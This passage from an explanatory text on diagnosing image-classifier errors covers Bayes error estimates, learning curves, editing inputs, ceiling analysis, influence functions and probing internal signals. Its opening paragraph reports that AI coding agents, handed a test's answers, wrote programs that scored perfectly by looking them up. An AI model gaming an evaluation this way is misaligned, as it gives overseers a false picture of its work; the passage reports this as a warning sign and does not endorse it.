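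A test error below the Bayes error rate is also a warning sign. Dai and colleagues gave AI coding agents the answers to a test and asked them to write a program that would do well on it. The programs often got every answer right by looking it up. Their average accuracy, measured against the true probabilities, was below the best achievable from the memos.

### Estimating the Bayes error rate from repeated labels

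If many people label the same picture, the split in their answers can replace the unknown probability η(x). *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the irreducible error by averaging the minority's share over all pictures. If 100%, 90% and 60% of people see a cat in three pictures, the minority shares are 0%, 10% and 40%, and the estimate is 16.7%. The method needs neither a model nor the pictures, which is useful when medical records are confidential.

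Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error rate on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, which they divided into two classes: tops, coats and dresses, and everything else. Their estimate was 3.48%. A standard network, ResNet-18, had an error rate of 3.85% when they compared its predictions with randomly drawn human answers. By this measure, a better model could remove only about a tenth of the network's errors.

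But a shirt or coat rarely looks like a shoe or a bag, so careless answers probably account for part of the 3.48%. The figure estimates the lowest error rate a classifier can reach when predicting one person's answer, which may be well above the lowest it can reach when predicting the correct class.

Ishida and colleagues ran into a related problem with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A leading network of the time had an error rate below the estimated Bayes error rate, which should be impossible. They suspected that the network had memorized test pictures, but its error rate stayed below the estimate on a new test set. The more likely explanation is that the original and repeated labels came from different procedures. The original labels came partly from the search terms used to find the full-size photographs, whereas the people who supplied the repeated labels saw only versions shrunk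 to 32 by 32 pixels. These people were less certain, which raised the estimate. When the researchers drew the test labels from these people's answers too, the network's error rate was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) corrects for this with isotonic calibration. The method sorts the pictures by the share of people who chose a class, then fits a non-decreasing curve to the original labels. If 75% of people see an animal in certain pictures, but 99% of those pictures were originally labeled "animal", the method replaces 75% with 99%. The estimate approaches the true rate as the number of pictures grows, provided people's answers put the pictures in the right order. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected answers gave much higher estimates than the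 corrected ones.

A method's estimate of the Bayes error rate can be wrong even when its predicted probabilities match the average class frequencies. Suppose two equally common classes never look alike, so the Bayes error rate is zero. A method that gives every picture a 50% probability of belonging to each class would match those frequencies but estimate the error rate at 50%.

Having too few labels per picture causes the opposite mistake, an estimate of irreducible error that is too low. If people in general are evenly split on a picture, the minority share should be 50%. With three labels it can only be 0% or 33%, and it averages 25%. With 50 labels it averages about 44%. The bias is much smaller for pictures on which nearly everyone agrees. For CIFAR-10, with about 50 labels per picture, Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate is on average at most 0.276 percentage points too low,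 whereas the earlier guarantee allowed an error of 55.7 points. The new guarantee is of little use here, because it assumes a Bayes error rate of at most 0.05%. Since the estimate can't be negative, that assumption alone means it can't be more than 0.05 points too low.

Older methods use ordinary data with one label per example. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each example the label of the most similar training example. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) restates a 1967 result that, with unlimited data, this classifier's error rate is at most twice the Bayes error rate. An error rate of 8% would therefore put the Bayes error rate between 4% and 8%. With limited data, however, the nearest example may not be very similar. In the simulated peer-review and credit-risk tasks, Dai and colleagues found that the ranges from such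 methods often lay entirely above the true rate, even with 4,000 examples, so a team that relied on them might stop improving a classifier too early.

Researchers can test a method for estimating the Bayes error rate on real data, where the true rate is unknown, by adding label noise. If they replace half of the labels in a two-class dataset with coin flips, the Bayes error rate becomes 25% plus half its original value. If the best known classifier had an error rate of 4% on the original data, the new Bayes error rate must lie between 25% and 27%, so an estimate of 30% is wrong. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the datasets that Ushio and colleagues tested this way.

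These estimates are for two classes. A team with more classes could group them into two, as in the clothing example, but the result would not count confusions within a group. The overall error rate can also mislead when one class is rare. If 1% of X-rays show a disease, a classifier that never predicts it has an error rate of only 1%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore estimates the best possible AUC and the best possible average of the two classes' error rates.

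### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error rate changes with the size of the training set. To draw one, a team trains the same kind of model on, for example, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pictures. The results below are invented.

| Training pictures | Classifier A, training error | Classifier A, error on unseen pictures | Classifier B, training error | Classifier B, error on unseen pictures |
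|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 22% | 6% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 17% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 13% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 8,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Both classifiers end with a 10% error rate on unseen pictures, but the team wants 5%. Classifier A has too little data. Its error on unseen pictures is still falling quickly and is far above its training error, so another 8,000 pictures would probably help. Classifier B is unsuitable for the task. Its training error is already 9%, and training error normally rises with more data because a larger set is harder to fit. Error on unseen pictures is usually higher than training error, so more data alone would almost certainly not bring B's error on unseen pictures down to 5%.

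*Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a learning curve by the error rate with the full training set and by "data-reliance", which measures how much the error rate would change with the amount of data. Two classifiers can have the same error rate with the full training set even if one has much higher data-reliance.

If a network memorizes its training set, its training error stays near zero, so only its error on unseen images is informative. If that error levels off well above the estimated Bayes error rate as the training set grows, the cause is probably the network's design or the training method.

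Extending a learning curve beyond the measured sizes is risky. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly spreadsheet-style tables. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, in which the error rate falls steadily but more and more slowly. Some rose to a peak before falling again, some got worse and never recovered, and some dropped suddenly. The share of such curves was 1.5% for decision trees but 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. These datasets are much smaller than those used to train large image models, so the percentages may not apply to those models.

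Small training sets also give erratic results, because a random sample of ten pictures may contain hardly any cats. Ng suggests averaging over several random samples if the curve is too uneven to read.

### Dividing the errors within one category

The same subtraction works within a category from a manual review, as long as the category describes the input. Suppose blurry pictures make up 10% of the website pictures and 50% of the phone pictures. The table shows two situations that would each produce the overall error rates of 1%, 5%, 6% and 10% given earlier.

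| Situation | Pictures | People | Training pictures | Unseen website pictures | Phone pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur hides the animal | Blurry | 10% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| | Sharp | 0% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Too few blurry training pictures | Blurry | 1% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| | Sharp | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In both situations, the detector does as well on blurry phone pictures as on blurry website pictures, and the same is true of sharp pictures. The data mismatch of 4 points arises only because a larger share of the phone pictures are blurry.

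The remedies differ, however. If blur hides the animal, people would also get 5% of the phone pictures wrong, and asking users for a sharper picture would help more than collecting blurry ones. If people can recognize the animals, and the detector does well on the blurry pictures it was trained on but not on new ones, more blurry training pictures should reduce the 10-point gap. Ng recommends the same comparison between training and new examples for a speech recognizer that does badly on recordings made in cars. If it handles the car recordings in its training set but not unseen ones from the same source, more car recordings are likely to help.

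If most of a category's error is avoidable bias, Ng sometimes reads about 100 misclassified training examples. A reviewer can sort these in the same spreadsheet as development errors and check whether a person could have answered correctly from the same input.

Dividing the data leaves fewer examples for each estimate. Of 1,000 unseen website pictures, only about 100 would be blurry, and 15 errors among them are compatible with a true error rate between 9% and 23%. This range is narrow enough to distinguish the two situations, because the training error on blurry pictures is 5% in one and 14% in the other.

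## Testing whether a proposed cause produces the errors

Suppose a cat detector mistakes 40 zoo lions for house cats. Most of the photographs are blurry, and most show a concrete floor. Both properties have high error ratios, but zoo visitors often photograph lions through scratched glass, so blur and concrete tend to occur together. One of them may have no effect on the classifier. Counting errors can separate their effects only if the team also has enough sharp photographs of lions on concrete and blurry ones of lions on grass. Otherwise, the team has to change one property without changing the other and rerun the classifier.

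A team can test a proposed cause by changing the input, one stage of a larger system, the training data or the network's internal signals. The work tends to increase in that order.

### Editing the input

An analyst can test whether the floor causes the errors by cutting out each lion and placing it on another background, and whether blur causes them by sharpening the photographs. In a text, changing one word may be enough. If a spam filter blocks "Are you free on Friday?" but accepts "Are you available on Friday?", the word "free" caused the error. Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test by replacing distracting names with a symbol.

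Counting the errors that an edit corrects can overstate the effect of the suspected cause. Some misclassified images are near the decision boundary, so almost any edit will move a few of them into the right class. The team therefore needs to compare the edit with a neutral one that uses the same software but leaves the suspected cause in place. It should also run both edits on correctly classified images. These are invented results for 1,000 photographs of animals on concrete, 100 of them misclassified.

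| Edit | Errors that turn correct | Correct predictions that turn wrong | Errors afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the concrete with another surface | 40 of 100 | 15 of 900 | 75 |
| Replace the concrete with different concrete | 12 of 100 | 14 of 900 | 102 |

The neutral edit corrected 12 errors even though the floor was still concrete, so removing the concrete probably accounts for about 28 of the 40 corrections. The neutral edit also made 14 correct predictions wrong, so it did not reduce the number of errors overall.

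Correctly classified images can also reveal a badly chosen replacement. If the classifier has learned that dry grass means "great cat", moving the lions onto dry grass will correct many errors even if the concrete never mattered. The classifier would then also label house cats on the same grass as great cats. Testing several backgrounds, including plain gray, makes it less likely that the concrete is wrongly blamed.

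To test whether blur makes a classifier mistake lions for house cats, it is easier to blur sharp photographs of lions that it labels correctly than to sharpen blurry ones that it gets wrong. Sharpening is also a weaker test, because software cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded and may invent some. If the classifier labels the lions as house cats once the photographs are blurred, blur is enough to cause such errors, although something else may have caused the original ones. An error can remain after a real cause is removed if another cause is sufficient by itself.

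#### Removing a worker from a building site

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) edited photographs to investigate false alarms by two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The models had to answer "hazard" if a worker was within or close to an excavator's operating zone, and "safe" otherwise. Zhou erased all the workers from each photograph and pasted one of them back, once near the excavator and once far from it. This produced 355 scenes, each in three versions.

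| Version | Correct answer | Qwen answers "hazard" | InternVL answers "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker near the excavator | Hazard | 84.8% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | Safe | 76.1% | 100% |
| No worker | Safe | 11.0% | 100% |

Moving the worker away from the excavator lowered Qwen's share of "hazard" answers by 9 percentage points, while removing the worker lowered it by another 65. Qwen's answers apparently depend much more on whether a worker and an excavator appear together than on the distance between them.

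Adding a distant worker raised InternVL's score for "hazard" relative to "safe" by 3.26 on average, and moving the worker close raised it by a further 1.03, but neither change altered any of its answers. A team that counted only changed answers would have concluded that the worker had no effect. Recording the scores as well is particularly useful when a classifier is very confident.

All three versions share the same edited background, so traces of the erased workers cannot explain the differences between them. But only two contain a pasted figure, so the models may be reacting to pasted objects in general. Pasting in a traffic cone instead of a figure would test this.

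The evidence from unedited photographs is mixed. Qwen answered "hazard" for 34% of 50 photographs with an excavator but no worker, and for 48% of 50 with a worker far from the excavator. This gap is much smaller than in the edited scenes, though the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways. In another 70 photographs, which showed workers and excavators but no breach of the safety rule, Qwen answered "hazard" for 62 (89%).

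#### Edits that change something else

Image-editing programs often change more than the user requested, because they have learned which properties usually go together. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes an editor that tended to remove makeup when it altered feminine features. If a classifier's prediction changes after such an edit, the loss of makeup may be the reason. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example of an edit that changed hair color, gender and makeup at once. It also warns about edits that paint masks or textures onto faces. Such edits can change a prediction without changing any property a person would recognize.

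People therefore need to inspect the edited images. Zhou rejected 420 of the first 500 pairs of near and far images, mostly because the worker was too small to identify, and repaired many of them. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), two readers judged edited chest X-rays without knowing which method had produced them. An edit counted as valid only if it made the requested change, left everything else alone and had no visible faults.

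In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an editing program removed an object from each image. As a neutral edit, it also redrew each image in a separate run without removing anything. Removing the object shifted the models' predictions more than redrawing did, so editing artifacts alone do not explain the shifts. Three people checked 60 of the edited pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgments the program had removed the right object.

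#### Counting an error as fixed if any edit works

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized and cropped each ImageNet image in 324 ways to test whether poor framing causes errors. ResNet-50 classified 75.75% of the images correctly with the standard crop, and 96.78% with at least one of the 324.

Luck could explain some of this gain, but not most of it. Guessing 324 different classes out of 1,000 would include the right one 32.4% of the time. With only the 36 most useful crops, the figure was still 94.46%, compared with 3.6% for 36 different guesses.

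The result shows that the network can recognize nearly all the objects in at least one crop. Zooming in both enlarges the object and removes its surroundings, so the result does not explain why the standard crop failed. The count also ignores crops that spoil a correct prediction, as long as another crop of the same image works.

A single crop chosen in advance is a fairer test. Enlarging the center of every image raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. However, ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so this test has the same weakness as editing only errors. The model would probably have classified some of the images correctly after any change.

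### Replacing one stage with perfect output

Some systems pass an input through several stages, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a wrong answer. To find out how much one stage's mistakes reduce accuracy, a team can replace the stage's output with correct output prepared by hand and measure the whole system's accuracy. This procedure is often called ceiling analysis.

Ng teaches it with an invented face-recognition system that removes the background, finds the face, outlines the eyes, nose and mouth, and passes the results to a classifier that identifies the person. Each row of the table adds one more perfect stage to those above it.

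| Stage given perfect output | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | – |
| Background removal | 85.1% | 0.1 |
| Face detection | 91% | 5.9 |
| Eyes | 95% | 4 |
| Nose | 96% | 1 |
| Mouth | 97% | 1 |
| Final classifier | 100% | 3 |

Ng concludes that face detection and the eyes offer the most room for improvement. Even a perfect background remover would add only 0.1 points.

These gains depend on the order in which the team replaces the stages. Perfect output from the final classifier is the right name, so replacing that stage first would raise accuracy from 85% to 100% and leave no gain for the others. Hand-drawn outlines of the eyes might also correct errors that began with a badly placed face, and the team would credit those corrections to the eye stage if it replaced that stage before face detection. Replacing the stages in the order the data passes through them avoids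 this problem, because each stage then receives perfect input before the team judges it.

The test can still understate a stage's importance, because the later stages learned from imperfect input and may handle perfect input poorly until the team retrains them.

#### Object detectors

An object detector's errors have no such natural order. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorted the false detections of two leading detectors by type and measured how much average precision would rise without each type. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds many objects with few false detections.

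Between 9% and 24% of the most confident false detections of animals and vehicles were background mistaken for an object. Yet removing every false detection of this type would have raised average precision by only about 0.02 for animals and 0.04 for vehicles.

This is partly because precision is a ratio. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes, of which 50 are correct, 25 contain only background and 25 contain a similar animal. Its precision is 50%. Removing the background boxes raises it to 50/75, or 67%, and removing the similar animals as well raises it to 100%. Removing the background boxes therefore adds 17 points if it is done first, but 33 if the similar animals have already been removed.

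Bolya and colleagues give figures for a real detector with an average precision of 58.1 out of 100. Removing all its false detections would add 15.9 points, and eliminating all its misses would add 17.8. Doing both would add 41.9, bringing the score to 100.

| Order of correction | Gain from false detections | Gain from missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Each corrected separately | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| False detections first | 15.9 | 26.0 |
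| Missed objects first | 24.1 | 17.8 |

The separate gains add up to 33.7 points, because the other 8.2 appear only when both kinds of error are removed. The small gain for background detections in 2012 is therefore a reasonable estimate if a team plans to fix only those errors, but it is probably too low if the team expects to fix other types too.

The result also depends on what counts as perfect output. Hoiem and colleagues distinguished between deleting a badly placed box and moving it to the right place. Moving it helps more because it adds a correct detection as well as removing a false one.

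Simulating a correction may also reveal only the symptom and not the faulty component. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), most of the errors that *TIDE* labels as bad localization come from the part of the detector that assigns classes. For example, a detector might propose a well-placed box but score it so low that it discards the box and keeps only a badly placed one. Moving the remaining box by hand would correct the error, but training the detector to place boxes more accurately might not.

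### Tracing errors to training examples

An ordinary image classifier is a single network, without separate stages whose output a person could replace, but a team can change its training examples. For example, a classifier may mislabel lions on concrete because its training set contains hundreds of house cats on patios. The direct test is to remove those photographs, retrain the network and check whether it now labels the lions correctly.

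It is hard to know which photographs to remove. Testing a million training images one at a time would take a million training runs, so researchers have developed ways to estimate which ones contribute to the errors.

#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing one training example without retraining. Koh and Liang brought the idea from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It uses the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is and that training tries to reduce. For a training example z and a misclassified example t, the estimated change in the loss on t after removing z is

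(1/n) · g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradients g_t and g_z describe how the losses on t and z respond to small changes in the network's parameters, and the matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. A positive result means that removing z would make the prediction for t worse, and a negative result means that removing it would make the prediction better. A training image of a house cat on concrete could easily have a negative result for an image of a lion on concrete, because training the network to label the first image "house cat" raises the loss on the second.

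The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing an example moves the parameters only slightly. Deep networks often break these assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

Bae and colleagues interpreted influence estimates more favorably in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They agreed that the estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks, but found that they match much better the effect of removing an example while keeping the network near its current parameters and predictions. The estimates may therefore help a team find suspicious examples even if they do not predict what a newly trained network would do.

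#### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a network's output on one chosen example from the list of training examples it learned from. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced the method in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained many networks on random subsets of a training set and recorded each network's margin on the chosen image, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then fitted the equation

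margin ≈ w_0 + the sum of w_i over all training images i in the subset.

Suppose the predicted margin for a zoo lion is −0.5, and each of 100 house cats on concrete has a weight of −0.01. Removing all 100 should raise the margin by 1.0, to +0.5, and correct the error.

Ilyas and colleagues found that such simple equations accurately predicted the effect of removing training images on CIFAR-10. But they had to train hundreds of thousands of small networks, and few teams would have the computing power to do this with a large model. Later methods, such as *TRAK* (2023), approximate the result with far fewer networks.

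#### Removing the examples and retraining

Both methods only predict the effect of removing examples, so the team still has to remove the identified examples and retrain. It should do this several times, because networks that differ only in their random starting weights can disagree about many images. It should also compare the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen house cats. If 22 of the 40 lion errors disappear on average without the identified photographs, and 9 disappear without the random ones, then about 13 of the corrections are due to removing those particular photographs.

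That would show that these photographs contribute to the errors, but not which of their features is responsible. They might share a camera angle as well as a concrete floor. Editing the floor in the misclassified photographs could help separate the effects of the two.

Estimates for single examples can also miss a harmful group. If the training set has 300 similar photographs of house cats on concrete, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 299 have the same effect on the network. Neither method can identify photographs that are missing from the training set. To test whether the detector fails because it was trained on too few lions, the team has to add more photographs of them.

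### Reading the network's internal signals

A network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict a property of the image from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new images, the numbers contain information about that property.

Zhou trained probes to detect the worker, the excavator and whether the worker was near or far. The distance probe for Qwen correctly ranked a random near image against a random far one 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen's own answer scores. For InternVL, the figures were 91% and 63%. Both models therefore contained more information about distance than their answers reflected.

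Zhou then assigned each of Qwen's errors to the earliest stage at which the evidence failed:

- **Perception:** a probe failed to find the worker or the excavator.
- **Relation:** the probes found both, but the distance probe was wrong.
- **Reasoning:** all three probes were right, but the answer was wrong.
- **Decision:** the remaining errors, in which a probe for hazardous scenes disagreed with the answer.

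| Earliest failing stage | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 22 (8%) | 5 (9%) |
| Relation | 47 (18%) | 21 (38%) |
| Reasoning | 154 (59%) | 4 (7%) |
| Decision | 40 (15%) | 25 (45%) |
| Total | 263 | 55 |

The first three definitions cover every possible error, so it is unclear what separates "reasoning" from "decision". Together, these two stages contain 194 of the 263 false alarms (74%). Zhou concludes that Qwen usually had the evidence for answering "safe" but did not use it, so better object recognition would probably not help much.

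#### Information that a probe finds but the model may not use

The main objection to this method, which Zhou acknowledges, is that a model may not use the information that a probe can find. A cat detector's signals might reveal the color of the sky even if the color has no effect on its predictions. Similarly, a successful distance probe does not show that Qwen had computed the distance in a form that could affect its answer.

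The distance probe was wrong on about 25% of all images, and on 47 (20%) of the 241 false alarms in which the probes found both objects. The "relation" errors could therefore largely be the probe's own mistakes. It would help to compare this 20% with the probe's error rate on the 92 distant workers that Qwen correctly called safe. If the two rates are equal, the probe's mistakes do not help to explain the false alarms.

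The distance probe also failed on ordinary photographs. Its AUC on 140 unedited images was 0.52, barely better than guessing. It may have learned something specific to pasted workers, so the shares in the table may not apply to real building sites.

#### Changing the signals

Changing a signal and checking whether the answer changes gives better evidence that the model uses it. Zhou swapped the signals at the end of the prompt in Qwen's late layers between the near and far versions of a scene, and this reversed the usual difference in their hazard scores. However, signals so close to the output may already contain the answer, so swapping them reveals little about the evidence the model used to reach it.

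Zhou also tested the explanation more directly by shifting Qwen's signals toward "safe" only when the distance probe indicated a distant worker. Qwen then answered correctly for 57.5% of the distant workers while still detecting 77.5% of the real hazards. When Zhou instead changed the threshold for a "hazard" answer, with the same share of hazards detected, Qwen was correct for only 35.5% of the distant workers. Making the answer depend on distance therefore reduced the false alarms, as expected under Zhou's explanation. The same procedure changed none of InternVL's answers.

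Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, describe a way to test a visual cue at every layer of an image classifier. They run the classifier on an image with the cue and on an edited copy without it. At one layer, they then replace the signals at the cue's location with those from the edited copy and let the classifier finish. If s is the original score for the predicted class, s_0 the score for the edited copy and s_r the score after the replacement, they calculate

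W = (s − s_r) / (s − s_0).

Suppose a photo of a lion on concrete has a "house cat" score of 5, which falls to 2 when someone edits out the concrete. If replacing the signals in an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9, so most of the concrete's effect still passes through that location. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, W is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

Wang and Lu found that the effect of a cue tends to spread beyond its original location through the layers, until replacing the signals at that location no longer removes it. The concrete may therefore still affect the classifier's output even when the value in a late layer is low. The method also depends on the edited copy, so a bad edit will distort the result at every layer.

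### Asking the model what it detected

Many companies do not give outsiders access to their models' internal signals, but if a model can answer questions, a team can try asking it instead. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, did this with models that describe scenes in a sentence. When a description left out an important object, they asked the model whether there was an object at that place, and then what it was.

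| Model's response | Type of error |
|---|---|
| It does not detect an object there | Detection |
| It detects an object but names it wrongly | Recognition |
| It names the object correctly but had left it out | Scene understanding |

One study compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 film frames and 100 ordinary photographs. The newest models made almost none of these errors. But for the four oldest models, the researchers judged detection from boxes drawn by an object detector, so part of the improvement could come from the change of method. They used only 200 images because they had to question the models by hand.

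Questions can also give the model a hint. Asking whether a person beside a wall is holding anything directs the model to a place it may have overlooked when it wrote its description. If it then finds the object, the researchers will record a scene-understanding error, even though the model originally failed to detect it. Asking the same question about people with empty hands would at least show how often the model answers yes when there is no object.

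Questioning a model and probing it can lead to quite different conclusions. When Zhou asked Qwen whether a worker was visible, it answered yes for only 55% of the images with a distant worker. Murlidaran and Eckstein's method would count the other 45% as detection failures, whereas the probe results attributed only 8% of the false alarms to perception.

The edited scenes suggest that Qwen's answers are also unreliable when it reports seeing no worker. It answered "hazard" for 76% of the images with a distant worker and reported seeing no worker in 45%, so it must have given both answers for at least 21%. It answered "hazard" for only 11% of the scenes with no worker. Therefore, in at least a tenth of the scenes, adding a worker changed Qwen's answer from "safe" to "hazard" even though it reported seeing no worker.

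Asking a model to explain its answer has similar problems. The 2026 study that compared removing objects with redrawing images found that models sometimes omitted an object whose removal had greatly changed their predictions and mentioned others that had hardly mattered. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) adds that a model may correctly list all the relevant objects and then give an answer that the list does not support.

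When probes and questions disagree, another edit may help. Zhou could paste in a larger worker at the same distance from the excavator. If Qwen raises false alarms because the worker is hard to make out, this edit should reduce them. If it raises them because a worker and an excavator appear together, there should be at least as many as before.

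## Using the findings to change the model or the dataset

A team that has found a likely cause still has to choose a fix. The engineers whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed often blamed errors on scarce, uniform or inconsistent data. Fixing such problems usually meant asking other teams for new images or labels, which was slow, expensive and not guaranteed to work. Comparing the possible fixes first is therefore worthwhile.

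### Ranking the possible fixes

The value of a fix depends on the maximum number of errors it could remove, the share of those it would probably remove, how much harm each error does and how much work the fix takes. In this invented example, a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays has made 100 errors, and each error fits only one category.

| Category | Errors (ceiling) | Likely share removed | Errors removed | Harm per error | Weeks of work | Harm avoided per week |
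|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm caused by a skin fold | 50 | 20% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| False alarm on a blurry image | 30 | 40% | 12 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Missed collapse in a patient without a drain | 20 | 40% | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The largest category comes last, and the smallest comes first because a missed collapse can be fatal, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time. This order depends on the harm ratings. If a missed collapse were rated three times as harmful as a false alarm instead of five times, its category would score 4.8 and come last. The team should agree on the ratings with doctors before calculating any scores, so that nobody can choose ratings to favor a project.

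The share of errors that a change will remove is usually a guess. A small trial, such as training with a tenth of the planned new images, can give a better estimate.

Researchers should also measure how much a model could improve if one type of error were eliminated. In *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (2015), the most confident false alarms of a pedestrian detector suggested that badly placed boxes were the main problem. The researchers then deleted every false alarm that touched a real pedestrian and recalculated the miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. It fell by only about 2 percentage points for every detector they tried, so nearly all the harmful errors were background mistaken for people.

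When every ceiling is low, as with the ImageNet mistakes, a remedy that cuts across many categories is usually the better choice.

### From error categories to a better pedestrian detector

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) covers the whole process, from examining errors to measuring the improvement. It uses the Caltech benchmark, which consists of videos filmed from a car in Los Angeles. The benchmark's standard score is the miss rate averaged over settings ranging from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image.

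Experts first marked the pedestrians in single frames, shown in random order so that the experts had no more information than the detectors. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts, so they had plenty of room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted 402 false alarms and 148 misses by a leading detector, Checkerboards. The false alarms fell into eleven categories, which formed three groups:

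- **Background:** the detector mistook something else for a person, mainly vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights. This was the largest group.
- **Localization:** the box touched a real pedestrian but was badly placed or was a second box for the same person.
- **Annotation:** the reference labels were wrong or incomplete.

Many of the missed pedestrians were small or partly hidden. Small pedestrians also tended to be blurry and badly exposed, so any of these properties could have been the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured size, blur and contrast, and found that the detector's scores were related only to size. They concluded that the difficulty was the small number of pixels. A reviewer who had just labeled the errors "blurry" might have chosen the wrong fix.

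Zhang and colleagues measured the ceilings by deleting the background errors and the localization errors separately. For most leading detectors, deleting either group improved the score by about the same amount. This differs from the 2015 result, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues extended the score to settings with as few as one false alarm per 10,000 images. Only the most confident false alarms count at those settings, and many of these were badly placed boxes. A ceiling therefore depends on the score a team wants to improve.

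#### Correcting the labels and changing the detector

Faulty labels were one source of the localization problem. The original annotators had drawn boxes on some frames, and software had filled in the boxes on the frames between. But people bob up and down as they walk, so many of the boxes were slightly off. Zhang and colleagues relabeled both the training and test sets. A detector trained on a different dataset provided an independent check. Its boxes had a median overlap of 0.84 with the new labels and 0.76 with the old ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

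They then improved RotatedFilters, a faster relative of Checkerboards, in four steps. Each row adds one change to those above it. Lower scores are better.

| Change | Original test labels | New test labels | New test labels, extended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.20% | 17.22% | 31.65% |
| Realign the old training boxes | 16.97% | 14.54% | 25.06% |
| Use the new training labels | 16.77% | 12.96% | 22.20% |
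| Rescore each box with a neural network, VGG | 16.61% | 11.74% | 28.37% |
| Adjust the boxes and merge duplicates | 14.16% | 10.00% | 20.77% |

The miss rate fell by 42% on the new test labels. These labels might favor a detector trained on labels of the same style, but the miss rate also fell by 26% on the original labels.

In the fourth row, VGG greatly reduced the background errors but caused other errors by giving high scores to badly placed boxes around real pedestrians. The standard score improved, but the extended one got much worse. The last step fixed this by moving the boxes and merging those that covered the same person. The finished detector took about 3.5 seconds per image, far too slow for a moving car.

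Two things make the final figure less certain. Zhang and colleagues sorted errors from the same test set they used to measure the improvement. This probably had little effect because their changes were general, but a fresh test set would have been better. The annotators also used the whole video to make the new labels, while the detector had only single frames. Patterson and colleagues advise giving annotators exactly the data that the system will receive, because otherwise the correct label may depend on information the system doesn't have. Some of the remaining misses may be people whom nobody could find in a single frame.

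### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each cause calls for a different remedy, and each remedy has a typical way of failing.

| Cause | Remedy | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference labels | Correct them in the training and test data | The team corrects only labels that disagree with the classifier |
| Unclear class definition | Rewrite the definition and relabel | People still disagree under the new wording |
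| Too few examples of a slice | Collect more | The new examples have the same flaw as the old ones |
| Too little variation in some property | Augmentation | The altered images no longer fit their labels |
| Spurious correlation | Reweighting, or augmentation that breaks the correlation | Almost no training examples contradict the correlation |
| Unsuitable model | Change the architecture | The new part is worse than the one it replaces |
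| Not enough information in the input | Let the classifier abstain | The classifier is confident when it is wrong |

**Correcting labels.** In a separate experiment with less training data, Zhang and colleagues tested which label corrections helped. The RotatedFilters detector had a miss rate of 33.0% when trained on the original labels. Removing false labels and adding missing ones lowered it to 25.9%, and also realigning the boxes lowered it only slightly more, to 25.7%. Loosely placed boxes still count as correct in this score, which may be why realignment added so little.

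**Rewriting definitions.** The codebook revisions described earlier improved the classes they targeted but hardly changed the average for political violence. Patterson and colleagues recommend keeping every definition in a shared document and telling the whole team about changes immediately.

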